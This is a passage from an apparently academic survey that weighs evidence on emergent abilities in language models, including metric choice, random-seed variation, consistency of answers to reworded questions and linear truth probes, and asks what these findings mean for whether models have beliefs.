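Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a set was right. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models.

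Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, dispute the BIG-Bench result. The formula behind it divides the total range of scores by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. They imagine four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median change is 10, which gives 8.5, too low to count as emergent even though the last step looks like a jump. They also think that changing the metric does not make performance predictable on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. The formula does seem to be a poor detector, but their imagined example has the same weakness as the real ones, because we can't tell a jump from a steep climb without knowing how far apart the last two models are in size.

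A different objection is that the smoother metric may measure the wrong thing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent? (2025)* points out that the dispute is also about what a score shows about real mastery of a task. Someone adding up a bill has little use for a total with four of its five digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and knew of no research on whether people's judgments of ability have thresholds.

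This matters for belief because some accounts seem to require a demanding metric. Suppose a researcher credits a model with a belief only if it gives the same answer to a question in forty wordings. If each answer is right with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, the model passes 1.5% of the time. At 0.99, it passes 67% of the time. Belief would seem to appear suddenly, even though the model's answers had become only a little more reliable.

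### Sharp rises under continuous metrics

Some rises stay sharp when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training loss, the average error in predicting the training text, instead of by size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and maths word problems in English and Chinese), models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

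To check whether the metric had produced the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and a version of the Brier score that covers all four options. Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score had started to improve earlier, but before the threshold no model beat 0.75, the score for giving each option a probability of 25%. The early improvement may mean only that the models were becoming less confident in bad guesses.

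Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, not a jump. In their formula, performance is zero while the loss is above a threshold and rises as the loss falls below it. If the rise starts from zero, as "gradually" suggests, a model just past the threshold performs almost exactly like one just before it.

Du and colleagues also found that models with the same training loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained, and that Pythia fitted this pattern too. Pythia's sizes and checkpoints can therefore be arranged in a single series by loss, which is probably a better guide to a model's place than its number of parameters or the computation used to train it. But loss can't order models from different families, because it depends on the training text and on how a developer divides that text into tokens.

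Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest why a score might stay flat and then climb. They compared 56 models on MMLU using a continuous metric, the squared difference between 1 and the model's probability for the correct option. They sorted the 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the weaker models did on them. As training computation increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the average stayed flat until performance on both groups was improving.

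One of the hardest questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The weaker models favoured "hot to cold without external energy" over the correct "cold to hot without external energy". Their answer would be right if the question didn't contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses at random, so the average score can stay flat even when models have learned a lot.

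Sorting the questions may itself produce part of this pattern. If the weakest models guess at random, the questions with the worst average results will tend to be ones on which slightly better models did worse, which is the trend Wu and Lo report. But they also used the trends below the threshold to forecast performance above it on three tests, and their forecasts beat those of a standard method. If such forecasts also work on other tests, a rise can be sharp but predictable, contrary to what Wei and colleagues concluded. On Wu and Lo's continuous metric, the jump on a test of questions in Persian became a smooth curve, but MMLU and arithmetic scores still rose sharply.

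An average can also hide sudden changes. If every pupil in a large class masters long division in a single afternoon, but each on a different day, the class average will climb smoothly all term. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes in loss, a continuous metric. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each token of the answer every 20 steps. Average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps. They then calculated how much of each token's improvement came from the parameters moving in particular directions, and grouped tokens that improved at the same time.

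In one of the resulting groups, 97% of the tokens required carrying a digit. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss never produced a group in which more than about half did. In 36% of the groups, the main change came after the average had levelled off. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for points of grammar, such as when to expect "to" or "from".

Kangaslahti and colleagues infer that a model either knows such a concept or doesn't, "with little middle ground". Their graphs support this better than their numbers do. They date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement accelerates most, but gentle curves have such a moment as well as steep ones. The 36% therefore measures when changes happened, not how abrupt they were. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities (2025)* reports another kind of gap under a continuous metric, in which models that differ only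 in their random seed fall into two clusters.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found an abrupt change in an even smaller model. They trained a network of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five random seeds. After about 230 to 250 passes through the text, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5. How evenly correct and incorrect words were spread through its output also changed, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

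They calculate the statistics they present as continuous from words already marked right or wrong, so these statistics have the same problem as all-or-nothing scoring. One of their main findings also has a simpler explanation. They counted correct words in stretches of 21 words and divided the variance of the count by its mean. This ratio started near 1 for correct words and ended well below it, while for incorrect words it did the reverse. If each word is independently correct with probability *q*, the ratio is 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for incorrect ones. Any rise in *q* from near 0 to near 1, fast or slow, would produce the same reversal. The change came at a similar time in all five runs, which is better evidence of a real shift, though weaker than the results for MMLU.

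### Whether a jump is enough for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides define emergence wrongly. They argue that in physics and biology, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised in a way that allows a new, simpler description, one that predicts what the system will do without tracking its smallest parts. For example, an engineer can describe water by its pressure and flow and ignore its molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change, though sudden changes sometimes accompany it.

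A sudden change is also not enough to show that an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only when it is complete. Adding the last piece makes it work at once, but nobody would call the result emergent. To show that a language model has an emergent ability, researchers would have to find a new organisation inside the network that explains the ability. Krakauer and colleagues consider one study promising because a sharp drop in loss coincided with the appearance of an internal structure for syntax. Overall, they find the evidence for emergent abilities in language models suggestive but incomplete.

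Wei and colleagues could reply that they had defined their term clearly and were free to use it as they did, but the stricter definition is closer to what matters for belief. Krakauer and colleagues describe everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a successful simplified theory of people, because it lets us predict what they will do without knowing anything about their neurons. An interpretationist would say that a model has beliefs if the same kind of theory works for it, and we can't tell whether it does from a curve of test scores, smooth or sharp.

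### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, from October, still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, then notes that Schaeffer and colleagues contest this. The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a steep curve under exact match or multiple-choice scoring is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model, and that some of the best-known examples disappear under other metrics. They explicitly did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. Their critics showed that the choice of metric does not explain every case. The strongest example is MMLU, where two groups using different models and different continuous metrics both found a flat stretch followed by a marked rise.

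Neither side has shown that a large model gains an ability in a single small step. Du and colleagues tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, or 1.4% of their longest training runs, and scores climbed gradually from one checkpoint to the next once the models had passed the threshold. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured more often, every 0.2% of a run, and saw some abrupt changes. But their models had at most 40 million parameters, fewer than the smallest of the eight main Pythia models, and the changes were in carrying digits and predicting prepositions.

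## Models of the same size that differ because of the random seed

Researchers who plot an ability against model size usually train one model at each size. Training again with another random seed would produce a different model, because the starting parameters and the order of the training text would change. To find out how much this matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (first titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*). On some tasks, whether a model had the ability at all depended on the seed.

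### Hundreds of seeds at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained each model from scratch on one of two tasks. In the counting task, the model gets two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer with its digits in reverse order, using labels that mark each digit's position.

Both tasks tested whether a model could handle longer examples than those it had trained on. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits. Each model size had 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

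At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one very high and one very low, which explains how one seed can give a smooth curve and another a jump. Among the counting models, seed 93 gave the most sudden rise with size because its models moved from the low cluster to the high one between two neighbouring sizes. Seed 205 gave the steadiest rise because its models stayed in a single cluster, whose scores shifted gradually. Researchers who had trained only with seed 93 would have reported an emergent ability, but with only seed 205 they would have seen nothing unusual.

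These two seeds are the extremes of 250, so the contrast is larger than usual. Seed 93 produces unrelated starting parameters for models of different sizes, so its curve is a series of separate random draws, one at each size.

### A gradual change in the chance of success

When scores form two clusters, the most common score can leap while the chance of success barely changes. Suppose that every successful run scores 95% and every failed run scores 5%:

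| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 52% | 52% | 95% |
| 60% | 59% | 95% |

If these rows are four model sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each of the middle two has a 27% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which would look like a breakthrough. The chance of the reverse, which would look like a collapse, is 23%, even though the larger size is slightly better on average.

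Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on addition tasks. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both grew gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three.

The results for counting were less regular. As the models got wider, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again, even though the successful runs kept improving. A larger model can therefore be less likely than a smaller one to have an ability.

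The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, based on how badly a model predicted the worst token in each answer. They were clear for addition and blurrier for counting, where the failed runs spread into a broad hump. Zhao and colleagues added this measure because their other metric gave credit only for fully correct answers, which can turn modest differences in reliability into very different scores and might have produced the clusters.

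The clusters themselves appeared abruptly. In the addition task, the smallest models all failed, and highly successful runs appeared once models had three layers or two attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up information from earlier tokens). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. The counting task has a similar limit. Single-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but none could count further, however wide they were.

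This is the best evidence in the study for a sharp boundary in size, but the steps in size are large. Going from two layers to three increases the number of layers by half, and going from one head to two roughly quadruples the number of parameters in each layer. Also, 200 failures out of 200 don't prove that success is impossible, because a success rate of 1% would produce that result about one time in seven.

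### Reinitialising part of a larger model

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture (20 for the 1.5B model) and tested the resulting models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

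For the 0.5B model, the scores again formed clusters, for example when multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mixture. The 1.5B model gave similar results. Here the continuous metric showed more clusters than accuracy did, because accuracy combined several groups of poorly performing models. Yet the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, meaning that the models predicted their training text about equally well.

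This method is an imperfect substitute for training whole models with different seeds. All the copies share the layers that Zhao and colleagues left alone, so they probably differ less than independent models would. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the effect of shared training in small models that predict text one character at a time. Copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than independent runs did. But erasing two trained layers does damage that ordinary training never does, and some of the clustering may reflect how well each copy recovered. The two Qwen models also trained for different numbers of passes through the data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

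It is also unclear what the low-scoring copies lacked. MMLU requires a model to know the answer and give it in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rises in MMLU scores to the format. A copy that failed might still have had the relevant facts in its untouched layers. It could then count as a believer on a representational account of belief, though this would be more doubtful on a dispositional account.

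A third experiment avoids the problem of shared layers. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

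Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent, but they did not all follow the same rule.

### How much the Pythia models vary

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) studied how much ordinary training runs vary by retraining the smaller Pythia models with new random seeds, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. They describe the results as largely stable. Models of the same size usually got similar scores on multiple-choice tests, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both 410M models whose training loss had suddenly spiked.

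This is mostly compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. That rule can't detect two equal clusters, because each would be only about one standard deviation from the average. On four of the eight tests, models of every size did no better than guessing, so there was no success that could vary between runs. Each score is also an average over many questions, so models with the same score can get different questions right.

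Models of the same size often give different answers when they are trained with different random seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared such models' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two models give the same answer to about five questions in eight. If answers are evidence of belief, two Pythia models with equal scores may differ in many of their beliefs.

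Models of the same size probably disagree most on the words that matter most for factual beliefs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of PolyPythias models of the same size. The models differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the" and "of". On rare words, they were less alike at the end of training than at the start. Larger models did grow more alike late in training, but the smallest did not.

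Individual abilities also vary between seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on completing a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten models at 160M and all ten at 410M did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though models of the same size learned at very different times. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

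Baherwani and colleagues traced this rise to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the checkpoint after the rise into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing performance. So the sharp rise reflected a real change inside the network and was not just a product of the scoring.

However, they used a single string for the main test, and they found that the same model could master different strings at different times. An average over many strings would rise more gradually, even for one model.

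The timing of other internal changes varies less between seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads that focus on the previous token appear at similar points in training across Pythia seeds, but not in the same layers. A researcher who looks for a belief-like representation in only one layer might therefore find it in one seed and miss it in another.

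Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3B models with different seeds. Three seeds are too few to reveal clusters, and an average over tests could hide them anyway. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly among 1.3B models, even when they all saw the data in the same order. Disagreement between seeds seems to shrink slowly with size. The trends Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found imply that a tenfold increase in parameters removes about 17% to 37% of it.

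### What the tolerance premise is about

When models are ordered by size, the tolerance premise (if a model has beliefs, so does its immediate neighbour) is less plausible than it sounds. A developer who trains a model with 1% fewer parameters has to start again from unrelated random numbers, so the new model will probably differ from the old one at least as much as two models of the same size with different seeds differ from each other.

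Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far apart the probabilities that Pythia models give to the same texts are:

| Models compared | Difference (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Late checkpoints of one run, 1,000 steps apart | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different seeds at 410M | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes, from 410M to 6.9B | 0.15 to 1.7 |

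Changing the seed therefore changes a model more than 1,000 steps of late training do. Someone who says that a 12B model has beliefs and a separately trained 11.9B model has none is distinguishing between models that differ in more than size, since one training run may have learned a capacity that the other failed to learn.

The premise could instead be about sizes, so that if models of one size have beliefs, so do models of the next size down. But it is unclear what this means when only some models of a given size have a capacity. If it means that most of them have it, there will be a sharp cut-off where the share with the capacity passes one half, even though the models don't change in any important way at that size.

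A more natural claim is that the chance of having the capacity is nearly the same at neighbouring sizes. This is plausible, at least above the minimum capacity, and it doesn't lead to a paradox. If the chance falls by 0.2 percentage points at each of 500 steps, it goes from 100% to zero without changing much at any one step.

A gradual change in the chance of success also doesn't show that "has beliefs" is vague. Even at a size where half the models succeed, each model may clearly have the capacity or clearly lack it, as each toss of a fair coin clearly lands heads or tails. The three-layer models that followed neither grammatical rule consistently are better candidates for borderline cases.

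The premise is most tempting for individual models that really are close, such as one network before and after a single training step. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found don't refute it, because their checkpoints were up to 1,000 steps apart. But two models of the same size can be on opposite sides of a jump at the same step, so the number of steps is as unreliable a guide as the number of parameters.

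PolyPythias stops at 410M, so if a capacity seems to jump or dip among the larger Pythia models, the cause could be size or the chance effect of a single seed. We can't tell which from the released models alone.

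## Giving the same answer to reworded questions

Someone who believes that the television series *Homeland* first aired on Showtime will answer "Showtime" whether asked where it premiered or where it originally aired. A belief is about the world rather than a particular sentence, so rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer. This is why consistent answers matter in dispositional accounts of belief.

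A model whose answers change when a question is reworded may have no view and only be choosing likely words, or it may have the information but fail to retrieve it from some wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) leans towards the second explanation for models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase. Such a model might still have the belief on a representational account, but it looks more like a borderline case on a dispositional account.

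### The ParaRel test

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called ParaRel. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. Each relation has 2 to 20 patterns that mean roughly the same thing, nearly nine on average. Researchers put a subject into each pattern, leave the answer blank and record what the model fills in.

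Nine patterns make 36 pairs, and pairwise agreement is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Elazar and colleagues measured it only for the 31 relations with a single right answer, because a model can give two different neighbours of Greece without contradicting itself.

BERT-large was the most consistent model tested, at 61%. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but answered "Madagascar" to a second wording and "Luxembourg" to a third.

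### Four sizes of LLaMA

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, used this test to compare models of different sizes. They first removed ambiguous entries, such as a games console listed as made by both Sony and Nintendo. The cleaned version, ParaRel*, covers 30 relations and 21,830 facts. They ran it on four sizes of LLaMA, a family that Meta released in 2023, so these are results for old models:

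| Parameters | Two wordings agree | Right under one standard wording | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 13B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 33B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Pairwise agreement rose by about one percentage point each time the model doubled in size. If it kept rising at that rate, perfect agreement would take more than twenty further doublings, which would make the model over a million times larger. In a series of models that each had 1% more parameters than the last, each step would add less than 0.02 points. There could still be a small jump between the four sizes tested, but there is no sign of one in these figures.

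Looking up relevant text was a better way to get consistent answers than increasing model size. Atlas, a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, scored 0.74 with only 330 million parameters. When Hagström and colleagues gave it the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, its score rose to 0.79, still well short of perfect.

LLaMA looks worse in the last column of the table. The 65B model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question 71% of the time, but it gets only 43% of facts right under every wording. Someone who requires only that answers be mostly consistent could credit it with many more beliefs than someone who allows no exceptions.

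### Why requiring every wording is harsher

Suppose a model gets a fact right in eight of nine wordings. Its pairwise agreement is 28 out of 36, or 78%, but the one wrong answer makes it fail the all-wordings standard.

If errors were independent, requiring a correct answer to every wording could make steady progress look like a late jump, as exact-match scoring does for long answers. The effect is weaker in practice because a model that gets a fact right in one wording is evidently more likely to get it right in the others. LLaMA 7B is right about two-thirds of the time on a single wording, so with independent errors it would get about 3% of facts right under all nine wordings. Its actual score on ParaRel*, where the number of wordings varies, is 36%. LLaMA's all-wordings score also shows no late rise, as it gained three points at each of the first two steps up in model size and one at the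 last.

The standard is also harsh in requiring the answers to be true. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show. That answer is wrong but steady, and people often have steady false beliefs. The all-wordings score therefore measures knowledge as well as steadiness, and a low score may only mean that the model is badly informed.

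### Newer model families

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions, including six sizes of Qwen3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the results on TruthfulQA when the Qwen3 models answered without reasoning at length first:

| Parameters | Average accuracy across wordings | Right under every wording | Right under at least one wording |
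|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.3% | 8.5% | 43.1% |
| 1.7B | 18.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| 4B | 38.6% | 16.9% | 63.0% |
| 8B | 49.9% | 31.9% | 68.3% |
| 14B | 60.8% | 41.2% | 74.3% |
| 32B | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |

Average accuracy rose most between 1.7B and 4B, by 20 points. The stricter all-wordings score rose most one size later, between 4B and 8B, by 15 points. However, each score comes from a single model and fewer than 400 questions, so this difference in where the largest gain falls could be due to chance.

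Reasoning before answering substantially raised the 32B model's all-wordings score, to about 70%, though on a smaller set of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 58.5%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty rewordings. A language model wrote them, and human checkers agreed that between 92% and 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the original. If each of nine rewordings has a 4% chance of changing the meaning, about three questions in ten will include at least one faulty version.

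On the factual tests, Faghih and colleagues compared grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) instead of answers, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. This can make a very weak model look consistent. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the 0.6B model got mixed grades on only 8% of questions, against 47% for the 1.7B model. But the 0.6B model got none of the original questions right and nearly always received the same failing grade.

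On school maths problems, the share of wordings that produced a model's most common numerical answer rose from 67% at 0.6B parameters to 83% at 1.7B and 90% at 4B, then levelled off at 92%. Consistency therefore improved most among the smaller models, with no sudden jump at larger sizes.

Other kinds of consistency do not reliably improve with size. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to people from different demographic groups and found no strong link between consistency and either size or release date.

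In one test of logical consistency, larger models did worse. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, reasoned that if "dog" is a plausible ending for "A Golden Retriever is a", "mammal" should be too. The share of such cases in which Google's Gemma 3 models did better than chance fell from 80% at 270 million parameters to 45% at 12 billion. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models showed the same trend. The larger models gave more of their probability to the specific word, "dog". That may reflect how natural the sentence is rather than doubt that dogs are mammals, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. In another of their tests, a word should fit either a sentence or its negation but not both. Scores on that test stayed between 16% and 23% at every size in all three families.

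Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, think that a model with a robust belief should also answer related questions correctly, much as Davidson thought that a belief needs other beliefs around it. Their measure, neighbourhood consistency, multiplies the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on related questions. If a model always answers the main question and seven of eight related questions correctly, but gets the eighth right only a tenth of the time, its score is 0.75, and the score falls to zero if it never gets the eighth right.

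They applied the measure to facts that a model had already got right every time they asked, and then showed the model other speakers giving a wrong answer or discussing a misleading alternative. Accuracy fell less for the facts with the highest neighbourhood scores than for those with the lowest:

| Model | Fall for the top 35% of facts | Fall for the bottom 35% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
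| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

So two facts that a model repeats equally reliably can differ in how firmly it holds them. Xu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B and found no clear trend in the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring facts. Neighbourhood consistency itself may still rise with size, because larger models usually know more facts and so would probably get more of the related questions right. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size, from 1B to 405B.

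### Whether answers become steadier with training

The best evidence on training comes from a series of small RoBERTa models, which other researchers had trained separately on different amounts of text. They are not checkpoints of a single run, so they can't show how one network changes from step to step. Elazar and colleagues gave them the ParaRel test:

| Training text (tokens) | Two wordings agree | Right under one standard wording | Right under every wording |
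|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37.1% | 11.2% | 2.8% |
| 10 million | 29.8% | 17.3% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 31.5% | 22.1% | 3.7% |
| 1 billion | 50.6% | 38.0% | 18.0% |

The all-wordings score barely moved while the amount of text grew a hundredfold, then rose almost fivefold at the last step. Ordinary accuracy also made its largest gain at that step, so the strict standard exaggerated an existing rise. Someone who saw only the all-wordings scores might think that stable knowledge had suddenly appeared.

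Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, trained models from the same series further on reasoning problems, then measured how often each model got two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. This figure rose fastest up to 100 million tokens, where the ParaRel scores had hardly improved, and more slowly after that. So whether consistency seems to develop early or late depends on the test.

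Consistency can also fall as a model learns. The model trained on the least text gave consistent answers more often than the next two did, but it also had fewer parameters, which may be the reason. Srikanth and colleagues found a clearer case when they varied the number of practice problems. Models that had seen very few were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem. As they learned to tell the problems apart, they became more accurate and less consistent.

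### Steady answers without belief

A believer should give the same answer however a question is worded, but its answer should also depend on the subject. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation ignores the subject and still has perfect pairwise agreement. When Elazar and colleagues used one as a baseline, it got 23% of facts right under every wording, more than the full RoBERTa-base model (16%). LLaMA's scores of 36% to 43%, on a slightly different set of facts, are therefore less impressive than they would be against a baseline of zero.

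ParaRel also makes agreement easier by limiting the possible answers. A model has to choose among answers that are correct for at least one subject in the relation. When the question is which continent a place is in, there are only five, so random choices would agree a fifth of the time. When no wording led LLaMA to the right answer, its answers still agreed about half the time at every size. Some of these consistent wrong answers may be steady false beliefs, and others may just come from a habit of choosing popular answers.

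Hagström and colleagues tested how much the wording and the answer options affected pairwise agreement:

| Cases compared | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer resembles the subject (the Nokia N9 is made by Nokia) | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Answer does not resemble the subject | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Both wordings natural | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| One wording awkward ("died at Edinburgh") | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Both wordings awkward | 0.35 | 0.39 |
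| Possible answers overlap (Glasgow and Scotland) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Possible answers do not overlap | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The objection is partly right. Models give the same answer more often when they can copy it from the question, and less often when the sentence is clumsy or two of the options could both be true. But consistency was still far from perfect when both wordings were natural, so bad test sentences don't explain all the differences in their answers.

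The comparison of wordings also suggests that some of LLaMA's improvement with size came from coping better with odd English rather than from holding steadier views about the facts. Between 7B and 65B, agreement rose by six points when one wording was awkward but by only one point when both were natural. These figures come from just six relations, which varied a lot.

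## Internal signs of truth and of the state of the world

On representational accounts, belief depends on what happens inside the model, so inconsistent answers don't settle whether it believes something. BERT-large could have an internal signal that Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam and still complete an oddly worded sentence with "Luxembourg". Researchers look for such signals with probes. They can run the same probe on models of several sizes, or on checkpoints from one training run, to see whether a signal grows gradually or appears suddenly.

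### How a probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher starts with sentences labelled true or false, runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer. Researchers usually take them from the last token, since by then the network has processed the whole sentence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the model's. The probe's weights define a "truth direction", and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher the probability.

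The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained one on 1,116 statements about cities and tested it on 478 others. A common score is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the probe rates three true sentences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true sentence has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe nearly always rates false sentences above true ones.

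A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that chooses between two answers, A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model answers A every time, yet anyone could work out the right answer from B's score.

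To test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found, researchers steer the model by altering its activations along that direction, then check whether the output changes. If it does, the direction can affect the output, but the model may not rely on it when nobody interferes.

### A truth signal that appears suddenly

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained only to predict text separate true sentences from false ones because falsehoods tend to occur together. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers whether a text has been false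 so far can therefore predict the rest of it better.

To see how this might happen, they trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models, on artificial sequences. Each sequence had a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, like "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest.

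The model memorised first, predicting the right attribute in over 99% of true sequences within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. It was just as confident after a false first pair, even though the second attribute was then random. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident after false pairs.

The small reward for detecting falsehood probably explains some of the delay. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is true reduces the average loss on the last attribute by at most

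H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of true sequences. This is a full bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Raising ρ did delay the signal, though it still appeared at 99.9%. When every sequence was true, it never appeared in the fully trained model.

The mechanism relies on memorised facts and on normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal state to a fixed length:

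1. When the model reaches the second subject, it mixes information from the first subject and the first attribute.
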